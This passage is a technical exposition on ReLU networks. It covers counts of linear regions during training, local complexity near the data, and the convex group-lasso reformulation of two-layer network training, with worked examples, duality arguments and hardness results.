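The theorem gives little information about trained networks, because $C_{\text{grad}}$ and $C_{\text{bias}}$ may not stay small once training begins. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick therefore trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST digits and counted regions during training along lines that each passed through the origin and a training image. Before training, each line crossed about as many regions as the network had units. The number dipped early in training and then recovered, and it stayed within a small factor of its initial value for all 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The networks reached 95% to 98% accuracy on test images.

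The average distance from a random input to the nearest boundary stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$. Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count started at about $N^2/2$ and showed the same dip and recovery.

The biases in these experiments had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so their density reaches about 400 and the theorem allows a great many regions near the origin. The counts on infinite lines and planes are a test of the $N^d/d!$ prediction more than of the theorem itself. (Multiplying all the biases by one positive number enlarges or shrinks the whole partition without changing the total.)

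Recognising digits might not require many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick also tried memorisation. When they replaced some MNIST labels with random ones, a network with 96 hidden units still had roughly 96 regions per line, and slightly more when it had more random labels to memorise. They then trained a network with two inputs and the same hidden widths to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The number of regions rose above 4,608, and rose further with more points, but stayed within a small multiple of the starting value. Training failed with the largest number of points.

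They concluded that depth may help more by making networks easier to train than by making them more expressive. But equal region counts don't imply equal expressive power, since a network with one hidden layer cannot represent $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$, which has only three linear pieces.

### Forcing a network to keep its regions

The weights that give exponentially many regions are sensitive to noise. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* tests this on a network of $3n+4$ units that computes a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the network's weights and biases removed most of the linear pieces.

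The low counts from 2019 therefore describe networks with standard random initial weights, all of which can change freely. In 2025, Max Milkert, David Hyde and Forrest John Laine published a method that forces ReLU networks to have exponentially many regions, both at initialisation and during training.

A modified tent map shows how a constraint on the weights can achieve this. Put the peak at an adjustable position $a$ between 0 and 1:

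$$T_a(x)=\frac1a\max(0,x)-\left(\frac1a+\frac1{1-a}\right)\max(0,x-a)$$

For every $a$, this function still folds the unit interval in two, so $L$ such layers give $2^L$ pieces wherever the peaks are. Training can move the breakpoints by adjusting the peaks but cannot remove any. This limits the network's flexibility, since each layer has only one adjustable number.

### Whole space, slices and paths

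The number of regions counted depends heavily on how much of input space the count covers. Restricting a network to a line or a plane gives a network with one or two inputs, so the dimension of the slice replaces $d$ in the formulas. The table applies the formulas to a network with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and three hidden layers of 64 units.

| Part of input space | Regions at initialisation |
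|---|---|
| A line | about 192 |
| A plane | about 18,400 |
| The whole space | at least $1.8\times10^{19}$ and at most $6.3\times10^{57}$ |

The last row follows from the network having few units relative to its inputs. The first layer's 64 hyperplanes are almost certainly linearly independent, so they make $2^{64}$ cells. For the whole network, the theorem gives only the trivial bound $2^{192}$. The low counts on MNIST therefore apply only to slices of the input space, and the network has far more regions overall.

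Most of a line through the origin and an image also lies far from any realistic image. To study the function near the inputs it is used on, researchers instead follow paths between data points or measure the density of region boundaries around the data.

### Fewer regions on harder tasks

Qi and Wei (2023), in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, observed that the same network expresses fewer regions when its inputs are more intricate. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, examined this by counting regions exactly. They trained a network with three layers of 32 units on randomly labelled random points in the square $[-1,1]^2$, adding points to make the task harder. The table shows the average number of regions inside the square over five runs.

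| Training points | Before training | After 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 |

(Hanin and Rolnick's networks with these widths started with about 4,608 regions because they counted the whole plane.)

The number of regions first rises with the number of points and then falls sharply. Qi and colleagues call the decline "expressivity saturation". With 10,000 points, the network also failed to form a useful boundary between the classes. Its hidden layers have only 2,208 weights and biases, so it probably could not memorise that many random labels. The decline is evidence of failed training, not evidence that a network can solve a harder task with fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick found a similar pattern in 2019. The number of regions rose as the network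 memorised more points, until training failed.

Changing the initialisation or the training algorithm did not prevent the decline. With 5,000 points, the network had 452 regions after 10,000 epochs in the original set-up, 579 with a different initialisation and 962 with plain stochastic gradient descent, all below the starting value. In three dimensions, the number of regions in a network of the same widths fell from about 12,657 to 12,209 after 100 epochs with 10,000 points, and to 6,163 with 100,000 points.

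The starting counts have a standard deviation of at most three regions across the five runs. Independent random weights should give a much wider spread, so the runs may have shared their initial weights. The averages may therefore describe fewer distinct networks than they appear to.

Qi and colleagues also measured the gap between what an architecture can represent and what it learns in training. They trained networks with three equal layers to fit functions of one variable with a known number of linear pieces, to within 0.02 everywhere. One unit per layer might be enough for four pieces according to the layer-by-layer bound, but the smallest network that succeeded had 36 units per layer. No network with up to 64 units per layer succeeded for 24 pieces.

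### Regions near the data

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define a density of regions weighted towards the data. They add a little random noise to the biases and calculate how much boundary lies near each input on average, per unit of volume. Averaging this over the data gives the network's local complexity, which is approximately

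$$\sum_{\text{units}}\mathbb E\bigl[\rho(z(x))\,\|\nabla z(x)\|\bigr]$$

A unit counts at $x$ only if a chain of active units connects it to the output. The formula has the same form as the one for the expected number of crossings along a line, but $\rho$ is now the density of the noisy bias around its trained value.

In one experiment, Patel and Montúfar trained a network with four layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images, with initial weights at twice the usual scale. Late in training, the local complexity and the average steepness of the function at the data both dropped, and the network became harder to fool with small changes to the images. In 2024, Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and colleagues had reported a similar drop in local complexity and connected it with grokking, a sudden improvement in generalisation or robustness long after the training error has come close to zero.

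Hanin and Rolnick found stable region counts over 20 epochs of training, measured on lines and planes that mostly lie away from the data. The later results show that the partition around the data can become simpler with long enough training.

Patel and Montúfar also prove an inequality that helps explain why fewer creases and greater robustness might occur together. Apart from small correction terms, the average steepness at the data is at most the product of the local complexity, a constant and the largest possible steepness of the later layers. A network with few creases near its data must therefore be fairly flat there, provided the later layers don't become steeper. In some of their other experiments the later layers did become steeper, and local complexity and robustness changed in more complicated ways.

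Even near the data, the measured density of regions can depend on the choice of path. In 2022, Setareh Cohan and colleagues studied networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from trial and error. Patel and Montúfar describe the study as finding a decrease in the density of regions along the agent's trajectories, while Qi and colleagues describe it as finding moderate growth in complexity. Both can be correct, because the density can rise along a fixed path while falling along the changing paths the agent takes as it learns.

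### Does a higher count mean a better network?

More regions mean more ability in a limited sense. A network needs at least $Q$ regions to represent a function with $Q$ linear pieces, so an architecture whose maximum number of regions is below $Q$ cannot represent it. The memorisation experiments also suggest this link, since networks that fitted more random labels had more regions when training succeeded.

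Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, object that many neighbouring regions can compute nearly the same affine function. For example, a chain of 1,000 segments can follow the shallow curve $0.01x(1-x)$ from 0 to 1. Neighbouring slopes differ by 0.00002, so the function is almost straight. The tent map has only two pieces on the same interval, but the area between its graph and the straight line joining its endpoints is 300 times as large as for the chain.

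Gamba and colleagues used this kind of area to measure nonlinearity in two convolutional networks, VGG8 and ResNet18, trained on the CIFAR image collections. They connected each of 1,024 training images to slightly shifted copies of itself, and recorded the number of regions along each path and the area between the network's output and straight-line interpolation. The rank correlation between the two measures, which would be 1 if both put the paths in the same order, ranged from $-0.15$ to $0.27$.

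Training on random labels should produce a more irregular function. For both networks, the area was indeed larger with noisy labels than with clean ones on at least 99% of the paths. The number of regions rose on most paths in ResNet18 but fell on almost all of them in VGG8.

Their other main experiment varied the width of ResNet18 on data with 20% wrong labels. As the network grew, its test error fell, rose to a peak where the network could just fit all the training labels, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The nonlinearity also peaked at that width and declined in wider networks. The number of regions kept growing throughout, so networks beyond the peak had more regions, smoother functions and lower test error.

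This is strong evidence against using the raw count to predict generalisation. It is consistent with the inequality of Patel and Montúfar, under which a low density of creases limits how steep the function can be, but a high density doesn't require it to be steep. Local complexity only partly addresses the objection, because it gives more weight to regions near the data but still counts a crease in full when the gradient barely changes across it. Gamba and colleagues suggest giving less weight to redundant regions, but still consider the count useful for describing what an architecture could represent.

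Plate and colleagues provide a different test by compressing trained networks, which removes regions. On a standard two-dimensional test function, networks with five layers of 25 units had 6,717 regions on average. Compression reduced the average to 5,670 but lowered the share of the function's variation that the networks explained only from 99.97% to 98.75%, so many of the regions were nearly redundant.

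Finding the minimum of the original networks took 147 seconds on average, compared with 49 seconds after compression. In a harder problem about turning biomass into gas, the solver could not finish any of the five original eight-layer networks within two hours, but it took less than three minutes on average with the compressed ones. The method also fixes or removes units, which leaves the solver with fewer binary variables, so the smaller number of regions may not be the main reason for the speed-up.

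Other results in the same experiments suggest that the number of regions doesn't determine the solving time. Networks trained with a penalty on large weights had more regions, 8,560 on average, but the solver needed only 10 seconds for them. Removing a fifth of the units from these networks and retraining them briefly halved the number of regions, yet the solver took 25 seconds. For the networks trained without the penalty, computing tighter limits on each unit's input beforehand cut the solving time from 147 to 49 seconds, as much as compression did, without changing the regions.

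## Turning two-layer training into a convex problem

*Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) turned the training of a two-layer ReLU network into a convex problem by listing the $P$ activation patterns of a single unit on a fixed data set.

A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so a method that only moves downhill can't get stuck at a worse local minimum.

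### Two sources of non-convexity

Take a network without biases that has $m$ hidden units, with weight vectors $u_j$ and output weights $\alpha_j$. Let $X$ be the data matrix and $y$ the list of $n$ labels. Training minimises

$$\frac12\Bigl\|\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max(0,Xu_j)\,\alpha_j-y\Bigr\|^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(\|u_j\|^2+\alpha_j^2\bigr)$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the squared loss, half the sum of the squared errors on the data. The second is weight decay, a penalty on large weights whose strength is $\beta>0$.

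This objective is non-convex because the ReLU switches on and off and because the hidden weights multiply the output weights. Both effects appear with one unit and one data point, $x=1$ with label 1, where the loss is $\frac12(\alpha\max(0,u)-1)^2$.

- **Switching.** Fix $\alpha=1$. The loss is $\frac12$ at $u=-1$ and zero at $u=1$, so the segment between these points has height $\frac14$ at $u=0$. The loss there is still $\frac12$, which is above the segment.
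- **Products.** Keep the unit on. The weights $(u,\alpha)=(2,\frac12)$ and $(\frac12,2)$ both fit the label exactly. Halfway between them, at $(1.25,1.25)$, the output is about 1.56 and the loss is about 0.16.

### The patterns of one unit and of many

A unit's outputs on the data are $D_iXu$ when its weight vector $u$ lies in the cone of the pattern matrix $D_i$, so the map from its weights to its outputs has $P$ linear pieces. From here on, each cone includes its boundary, where neighbouring pieces agree.

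Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, had already used activation patterns to train a two-layer network exactly, without weight decay. They first absorb the size of each output weight into the hidden weights, so that every output weight is $1$ or $-1$. Their algorithm then tries every combination of patterns and signs for the $m$ units. Once a combination is fixed, the network's outputs are linear in the remaining weights and the patterns become linear inequalities, so finding the best weights is a convex problem. The algorithm solves this problem for each combination and keeps the best result. (As printed, it adds up a separate loss for each unit, but the loss should apply to the sum of the units' outputs.)

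The running time is of order $2^m n^{dm}$, times a polynomial factor. It is polynomial in the number of data points when the input dimension and width are fixed, but exponential in the width. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes the method as the first to solve the training problem to provable optimality for a fixed architecture of this kind. Froese and colleagues later extended it to concave loss functions.

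The exponential growth comes from choosing patterns for all the units jointly. For 100 data points in the plane, no two on the same line through the origin, a single unit without a bias has 200 patterns, so there are 400 combinations of a pattern and a sign. Ten units have $400^{10}$ joint combinations, about $10^{26}$. The convex problem of Pilanci and Ergen needs only one block of variables for each pattern and sign of a single unit, which makes 400 blocks of two numbers each, however many units the network has.

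### From weight decay to a sum of lengths

Pilanci and Ergen used duality to prove their result, as outlined below. Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022) gave a more elementary proof in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. Their proof first removes the products of weights and then the joint choice of patterns.

As we saw earlier, multiplying $u_j$ by a positive number $\gamma$ and dividing $\alpha_j$ by $\gamma$ leaves the function unchanged. The unit's weight decay does change, and it satisfies

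$$\frac12\Bigl(\gamma^2\|u_j\|^2+\frac{\alpha_j^2}{\gamma^2}\Bigr)\;\ge\;\|u_j\|\,|\alpha_j|$$

because half the sum of two squares is at least the product of the two numbers. The two sides are equal when $\gamma\|u_j\|=|\alpha_j|/\gamma$. At a minimum of the training objective, the hidden weight vector of each unit is therefore as long as its output weight is large. Zeger and Pilanci describe this property as neural balance.

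Since we can always choose the best $\gamma$, we can replace the weight decay of each unit by $\beta\|u_j\|\,|\alpha_j|$. Now write $v_j=|\alpha_j|u_j$ and let $s_j$ be the sign of $\alpha_j$. The training problem becomes

$$\min_{v_j,\,s_j}\;\frac12\Bigl\|\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_j\max(0,Xv_j)-y\Bigr\|^2+\beta\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|v_j\|$$

Each unit now has one weight vector and a sign, so the products are gone. The penalty is the vector's length instead of its squared length.

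### Merging units

Suppose two units have the same sign and their vectors $v$ and $v'$ lie in the same pattern cone, with pattern matrix $D_i$. Their combined output is

$$D_iXv+D_iXv'=D_iX(v+v')$$

The sum $v+v'$ also lies in the cone, because adding two vectors in the cone preserves the inequalities that define it. A single unit with weight vector $v+v'$ therefore has the same output as the pair. Its penalty is no larger, since $\|v+v'\|\le\|v\|+\|v'\|$ by the triangle inequality.

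One unit for each pattern and sign is therefore enough. We no longer have to decide which patterns the $m$ units should have. Instead, we give every pattern two blocks of $d$ variables, $v_i$ for a positive output weight and $w_i$ for a negative one, and let the unused blocks be zero. The result is

$$\min_{v_i,\,w_i}\;\frac12\Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^{P}D_iX(v_i-w_i)-y\Bigr\|^2+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{P}\bigl(\|v_i\|+\|w_i\|\bigr)$$

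subject to

$$(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge0,\qquad(2D_i-I)Xw_i\ge0\qquad\text{for every }i$$

The squared error of a linear function is convex, and so is the length of a vector. The constraints are linear inequalities, which keep each block in its pattern cone. Without them, $D_iXv_i$ could have negative entries, which no ReLU unit can output. (Dropping the constraints gives the corresponding problem for gated ReLU units, which the next section covers.)

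Apart from the constraints, this is a group lasso, a fitting problem that penalises the lengths of blocks of coefficients. This penalty sets many blocks exactly to zero. If a block grows from zero to a small length $t$, the penalty rises by $\beta t$, while the squared loss falls by at most about $ct$, where $c$ depends on the current errors. When $c$ is below $\beta$, the block stays at zero. A penalty on the squared length would rise only in proportion to $t^2$, which is negligible compared with $ct$ when $t$ is small, so almost any improvement in the fit would make the block nonzero.

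In their longer 2023 paper, Ergen and Pilanci describe the optimal network as a sparse mixture of linear models, each applied to a subset of the data. The three points $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(1,0)$ from the first section have three useful patterns. One linear model applies to all three points, one to the first two, and one to the third. With two signs and two coordinates for each pattern, the convex problem has $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ variables.

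### The theorem and the critical width

Pilanci and Ergen proved that the convex problem and the original training problem have the same optimal value whenever $m\ge m^*$. The critical width $m^*$ is the number of nonzero blocks in an optimal solution of the convex problem. If there are several optimal solutions, we can take one with the fewest nonzero blocks.

Most of the proof is already in place. Rescaling and merging turn a network of any width into a permitted point of the convex problem without raising the objective. The convex optimum is therefore never higher than the training optimum. In the other direction, each nonzero block of a convex solution gives one hidden unit:

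| Block | Hidden weights | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| $v_i\ne0$ | $v_i/\sqrt{\|v_i\|}$ | $\sqrt{\|v_i\|}$ |
| $w_i\ne0$ | $w_i/\sqrt{\|w_i\|}$ | $-\sqrt{\|w_i\|}$ |

The unit's output on the data is $D_iXv_i$ or $-D_iXw_i$, as in the convex problem. Its hidden weights and its output weight each have squared length $\|v_i\|$ or $\|w_i\|$, so its weight decay equals the penalty on the block. The network therefore has the same objective value as the convex solution. It needs $m^*$ units, and any extra units in a wider network can have zero weights.

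Both blocks of one pattern can be nonzero in an optimal solution. For the data points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with labels $2$ and $-2$ and $\beta=1$, one optimal solution has $v=(1,0)$ and $w=(0,1)$, both in the cone of the pattern 11. The fitted values are $1$ and $-1$, which no single unit can produce because its outputs on different points never have opposite signs. In an earlier version of their paper, Pilanci and Ergen stated that only one block per pattern could be nonzero, and counted one unit for each pattern with a nonzero block. The later version counts every nonzero block.

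If the network is narrower than $m^*$, the convex optimum is still a lower bound on the training objective, but the network may not be able to reach it. The joint search of Arora and colleagues does not require a minimum width.

### Why so few units are enough

The convex problem has $2P$ blocks, but $m^*$ is at most $n+1$. Let $c_j$ be the length of the $j$-th nonzero block. Let $a_j$ be the output vector of the corresponding unit when its weights have length 1, multiplied by $-1$ if its output weight is negative. The fitted values and the penalty are then

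$$\sum_jc_ja_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad\beta\sum_jc_j$$

Dividing the fitted values by the total length $\sum_jc_j$ gives a weighted average of the vectors $a_j$, which have $n$ entries, one for each data point. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted average of any number of points in $n$ dimensions is also a weighted average of at most $n+1$ of them. In the plane, for example, every point of a polygon lies in a triangle whose corners are corners of the polygon. So $n+1$ units can produce the same fitted values with the same total length.

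At an optimum, we can remove one more block. If $n+1$ blocks are nonzero, their output vectors are linearly dependent, because each has only $n$ entries. We can therefore change the lengths $c_j$ by amounts in fixed proportion to each other without changing the fitted values. The total length must stay the same, since otherwise a step in one of the two directions would lower the objective below its minimum. If we continue until one of the lengths reaches zero, $n$ blocks are left. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) gives this bound of $n$ for a network with infinitely many units.

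The theorem extends to any convex loss. It also covers units with biases if a column of ones is added to the data matrix, but weight decay then applies to the biases too.

### An example with two data points

Let the data be $1$ and $-1$ with labels 2 and 1, and let $\beta=0.5$. Each unit has a single weight $u$ and no bias. If $u$ is positive, the unit is on only at the data point $1$. If $u$ is negative, it is on only at $-1$. The two useful patterns are therefore 10 and 01, and their blocks contribute

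$$D_1X=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad D_2X=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The constraints make $v_1$ and $w_1$ at least zero, and $v_2$ and $w_2$ at most zero. Both labels are positive, so a negative output weight would worsen the fit and add to the penalty. The optimal $w_1$ and $w_2$ are therefore zero. Write $a=v_1$ for the fitted value at $1$ and $b=-v_2$ for the fitted value at $-1$. The convex problem is now

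$$\min_{a,b\ge0}\;\tfrac12(a-2)^2+\tfrac12(b-1)^2+0.5\,(a+b)$$

The two variables can be optimised separately. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $a-2+0.5=0$ and $b-1+0.5=0$, so $a=1.5$ and $b=0.5$. The squared loss is 0.25 and the penalty is 1, so the objective is 1.25. Both blocks are nonzero, so $m^*=2$.

To read off the network, take square roots. One unit has $u=\alpha=\sqrt{1.5}\approx1.22$. The other has $u=-\sqrt{0.5}\approx-0.71$ and $\alpha\approx0.71$. Together they compute

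$$f(x)=1.5\max(0,x)+0.5\max(0,-x)$$

The weight decay in the original objective is $\frac{0.5}{2}(1.5+1.5+0.5+0.5)=1$, the same as the penalty in the convex problem.

The unit in a one-unit network can be on at only one of the two data points, so the network outputs zero at the other. The table compares the best choices.

| Network | Fit at $1$ | Fit at $-1$ | Squared loss | Penalty | Objective |
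|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| One unit, $u<0$ | 0 | 0.5 | 2.125 | 0.25 | 2.375 |
| One unit, $u>0$ | 1.5 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.375 |
| Two units | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

With one unit, the lowest objective is 1.375, above the convex optimum of 1.25, so the theorem fails without the width condition. There is also a poor local minimum at $u\approx-0.71$ and $\alpha\approx0.71$, where the objective is 2.375. Every small change to the weights raises the objective, because the unit remains off at the data point $1$. To reach the better solution, $u$ would have to change sign.

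Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and $\ell_2$-regularization on the loss landscape*, derived a general formula for one-dimensional data without biases. Let $X_+$ be the data with all negative entries replaced by zero. The slope of the optimal function for positive inputs has the size

$$\frac{\max\bigl(0,\;|X_+\cdot y|-\beta\bigr)}{\|X_+\|^2}$$

and the same sign as $X_+\cdot y$. A similar formula applies to negative inputs. In the example, $X_+\cdot y=2$ and $\|X_+\|=1$, which gives the slope 1.5.

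As $\beta$ increases, both fitted values shrink. The unit with negative weight disappears at $\beta=1$ and the other at $\beta=2$, so $m^*$ falls from 2 to 1 and then to 0. With one-dimensional data and no biases, there are only two useful patterns, so two units are always enough, however many data points there are. The bound $n+1$ can therefore be far larger than necessary.

With more than two units, the example has infinitely many optimal sets of weights, all of which give the same function. Eshima and Yamada's result implies that the squares of the positive hidden weights must add up to 1.5, the squares of the negative hidden weights must add up to 0.5, and each output weight must equal the absolute value of its hidden weight.

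### The proof by duality

Every minimisation problem with constraints has a dual, a maximisation problem whose value is never above the minimum. For convex problems the two values are equal under mild conditions, a property called strong duality. In their proof, Pilanci and Ergen take the dual of the training problem, simplify it using the activation patterns, and then take the dual again.

After rescaling, we can require each hidden weight vector $u_j$ to have length at most 1 and replace the weight decay by $\beta\sum_j|\alpha_j|$. For fixed hidden weights, finding the output weights is then a convex problem, whose dual has one variable $z_i$ for each data point:

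$$\max_z\;\tfrac12\|y\|^2-\tfrac12\|y-z\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad|z\cdot\max(0,Xu_j)|\le\beta\text{ for every }j$$

The full training problem minimises this value over the hidden weights. Pilanci and Ergen exchange the order of the minimum and the maximum, which can lower the value but not raise it. The constraint must now hold for every vector $u$ of length at most 1, not just for the $m$ hidden units. The resulting problem has $n$ variables and infinitely many constraints.

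The hyperplane arrangement makes the number of constraints finite. For $u$ in the $i$-th pattern cone, $z\cdot\max(0,Xu)$ equals $z\cdot D_iXu$, which is linear in $u$. All the constraints for this cone therefore hold if the maximum of a linear function, over the part of the cone within distance 1 of the origin, is at most $\beta$. By the duality of this smaller problem, that is true exactly when some vector $\lambda_i$ with no negative entries satisfies

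$$\bigl\|X^\top\bigl(D_iz+(2D_i-I)\lambda_i\bigr)\bigr\|\le\beta$$

The same condition with $-z$ in place of $z$ covers units with negative output weights. There are $2P$ conditions in total, two for each pattern.

The dual of this finite problem is the group lasso with cone constraints. Because $\beta$ is positive, setting all the variables to zero satisfies every constraint strictly, so strong duality holds. The optimal value of the group lasso is therefore a lower bound on the training objective. If $m\ge m^*$, the network built from the group lasso solution reaches this bound, so exchanging the minimum and the maximum did not lower the value.

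At the optimum, $z$ is the list of errors $y-f(X)$. The constraints keep the inner product of these errors with the outputs of any unit of length 1 between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, so adding a small new unit would increase the penalty by at least as much as it improved the fit. Zeger and Pilanci point out that the constraints holding with equality identify the patterns of the units in the optimal network.

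For the two data points, the constraints are $|z_1|\le0.5$ and $|z_2|\le0.5$, which describe a square. The dual problem is to find the point of this square closest to the labels $(2,1)$. That point is $(0.5,0.5)$, and the dual value is $2.5-1.25=1.25$, the same as the optimal objective.

Any $z$ that satisfies the constraints gives a lower bound on the objective, so the dual can also show how far a given network might be from the optimum. The best network with one unit has the errors $(0.5,1)$, which break the second constraint. Halving them gives the permitted point $(0.25,0.5)$ and a lower bound of about 0.84. Without knowing the optimum, we can therefore tell that the network's objective of 1.375 is at most 0.53 above it. (The true gap is 0.125.)

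### Infinitely wide networks

Earlier convex formulations used infinitely many hidden units. In 2006, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a hidden layer that contains every possible unit, so only the output weights need training. The network's output is linear in these weights, and a penalty on the sum of their absolute values keeps the problem convex. According to Zeger and Pilanci, Bengio and colleagues showed that some optimal solution uses at most $n+1$ units and trained the network by adding one unit at a time.

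Bach studied a continuous version of this problem and proved bounds on how well its solutions generalise. The hard step in both approaches is finding the next unit. Given the current errors $z$, we need a vector $u$ of length 1 that maximises $|z\cdot\max(0,Xu)|$, which is a non-convex problem. Bach tried to replace it with an easier convex one, but found no replacement accurate enough to give an algorithm that provably runs in polynomial time without needing an exponential amount of data.

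The expression to maximise is the one in the dual constraints, so listing the patterns solves this problem too. Finding the best $u$ within each cone is a convex problem, and solving $2P$ such problems covers both signs. Bach's difficulty remains in high dimensions, because $P$ can grow exponentially with the rank.

Ergen and Pilanci's claim that the earlier results do not apply to the finite networks used in practice seems too strong, since an optimal solution with at most $n+1$ units is an ordinary finite network. The infinite-width problem and the training problem also have the same optimal value once $m\ge m^*$. The advance in the 2020 result is a convex problem with a finite list of variables that we can write down before training. Bach notes that in the infinite-width formulation, nobody knows in advance which units the solution will use.

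### Kernel methods

Kernel methods make training convex by fixing the hidden units. For example, one can draw the hidden weights at random and train only the output weights, with a penalty on their squares. Gradient descent on extremely wide networks can behave similarly, because the hidden weights barely move from their starting values.

The matrices $D_iX$ in the group lasso are also fixed before training. The group lasso differs from a kernel method mainly in its penalty. If we drop the cone constraints and penalise squared lengths instead of lengths, the problem becomes a kernel method. Its kernel, which measures the similarity of two data points, is their inner product multiplied by the number of patterns in which a unit is on at both points.

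In the example with two data points, replacing the penalty with $\frac{\beta}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ gives the fitted values $2/(1+\beta)$ and $1/(1+\beta)$, or about 1.33 and 0.67 for $\beta=0.5$. Both values shrink as $\beta$ grows, but neither reaches zero. The penalty on lengths instead subtracts $\beta$ from each label and removes a unit when $\beta$ is at least as large as its label.

Bach found a similar contrast in the infinite-width setting. The function computed by a single ReLU unit generally has an infinite penalty if the penalty is on the squared output weights, but a finite one if it is on their absolute values. Bach showed that networks trained with the absolute-value penalty can adapt better than the kernel method to data whose labels depend on only a few directions in input space.

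### Comparison with gradient descent

Pilanci and Ergen compared the convex problem with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method that repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. They used five numbers, $-2,-1,0,1,2$, with labels $1,-1,1,1,-1$, and trained networks of 8, 15 and 50 units with biases, each from ten random starting points.

With 8 units, SGD got stuck at local minima. More runs reached the optimal value as the width grew to 15 and then 50. All three widths are above $n+1=6$, so networks with the optimal objective exist at each width. The failures at width 8 therefore came from the training method, not a lack of units.

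A unit with a bias has ten patterns on these five points, so the convex problem needs only 40 variables. Solving it took 1.2 seconds, compared with 421 seconds for SGD. SGD's running time depends on its settings and stopping point, so this ratio is not a good guide to other problems.

In a second experiment, Pilanci and Ergen used 50 labelled points in the plane, 50 hidden units and the hinge loss, a convex loss for classification. Most SGD runs ended slightly above the optimum. They reported that gradient descent reached an objective of 0.0032 in 890 seconds, while solving the convex problem gave 0.0026 in 118 seconds. Mishkin and colleagues later found that four of ten SGD runs ended at suboptimal points on an artificial classification problem that the network could fit perfectly.

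Success in these experiments means reaching a low penalised objective, but the global minimum is not always a useful network. If $\beta$ is too large, all the optimal weights are zero. Eshima and Yamada tested optimisers in this situation by training a network of 1,024 units on data about the resistance of sailing yachts. They divided the network's output by 1,024, which has the same effect on the optimal fit as multiplying $\beta$ by 1,024.

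When the penalty was strong enough, SGD drove the weights to zero, as the theory predicts for the global minimum, but AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, did not. AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step, so it does not exactly minimise the objective in the theorem. This can't be the whole explanation, because the related method Adam, with the penalty included in its objective, also failed to bring the weights to zero in a network of 128 units, even after a million epochs.

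## What the convex problem costs, and sampling patterns to reduce it

The convex problem has a block of $d$ variables for each of the $P$ patterns and each of the two signs, so it has $2dP$ variables. Each block must satisfy one inequality per data point, which makes $2nP$ inequalities. For the 100 data points in the plane from the previous section, $P=200$, and a standard solver can handle the resulting 800 variables and 40,000 inequalities. For 100 points in general position in ten dimensions, $P$ is about $3.8\times10^{12}$, and storing a single value for each variable would take about 600 terabytes.

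Interior-point methods, the standard algorithms for problems of this kind, repeatedly solve a system of linear equations in all the variables. The cost of doing so grows roughly with the cube of their number. Pilanci and Ergen give the total time as of order

$$r^3\left(\frac{n}{r}\right)^{3r}$$

This is the cube of $rP$ when $P$ is about $(n/r)^r$ and the data have only $r$ coordinates. Ergen and Pilanci later gave an expression with an extra factor of $d^3$, which comes from keeping all $d$ coordinates and using a looser bound on $P$. Both expressions omit a factor of about $e^{3r}$, which is constant only if the rank $r$ is fixed.

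For a fixed rank $r$, the time is polynomial in $n$, of degree $3r$. Doubling the number of data points multiplies the time by 64 when the rank is 2 and by about a billion when it is 10.

### How far the hardness results reach

Pilanci and Ergen state that no algorithm can avoid the exponential dependence on the dimension, even for two hidden units, unless P = NP. They cite *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (Boob, Dey and Lan, 2018), which proves a result for networks with exactly two hidden units, a further ReLU on the output and no weight decay. The convex problem has weight decay and assumes a width of at least $m^*$, so the result does not apply to it directly.

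Limiting the width is enough to make training hard. Froese and Hertrich (2023) proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given number of ReLU units, smaller than $n$, can fit a set of labels exactly, even for data in the plane. Their proof uses functions that are zero except along a straight stripe, where they rise to 1. Four units with parallel boundaries make one stripe. A group of data points restricts the stripe to a few directions, each encoding a choice in a logic problem.

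The convex problem can be solved in polynomial time for data in the plane. As Froese and Hertrich explain, this does not contradict their theorem, because the convex method has a different objective and may need about as many units as data points. With $n$ units, a network can fit any labels exactly, unless the same input appears with two different labels. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding a two-hidden-layer network that approximates a given function to a required accuracy with as few units as possible is NP-hard, even with one input.

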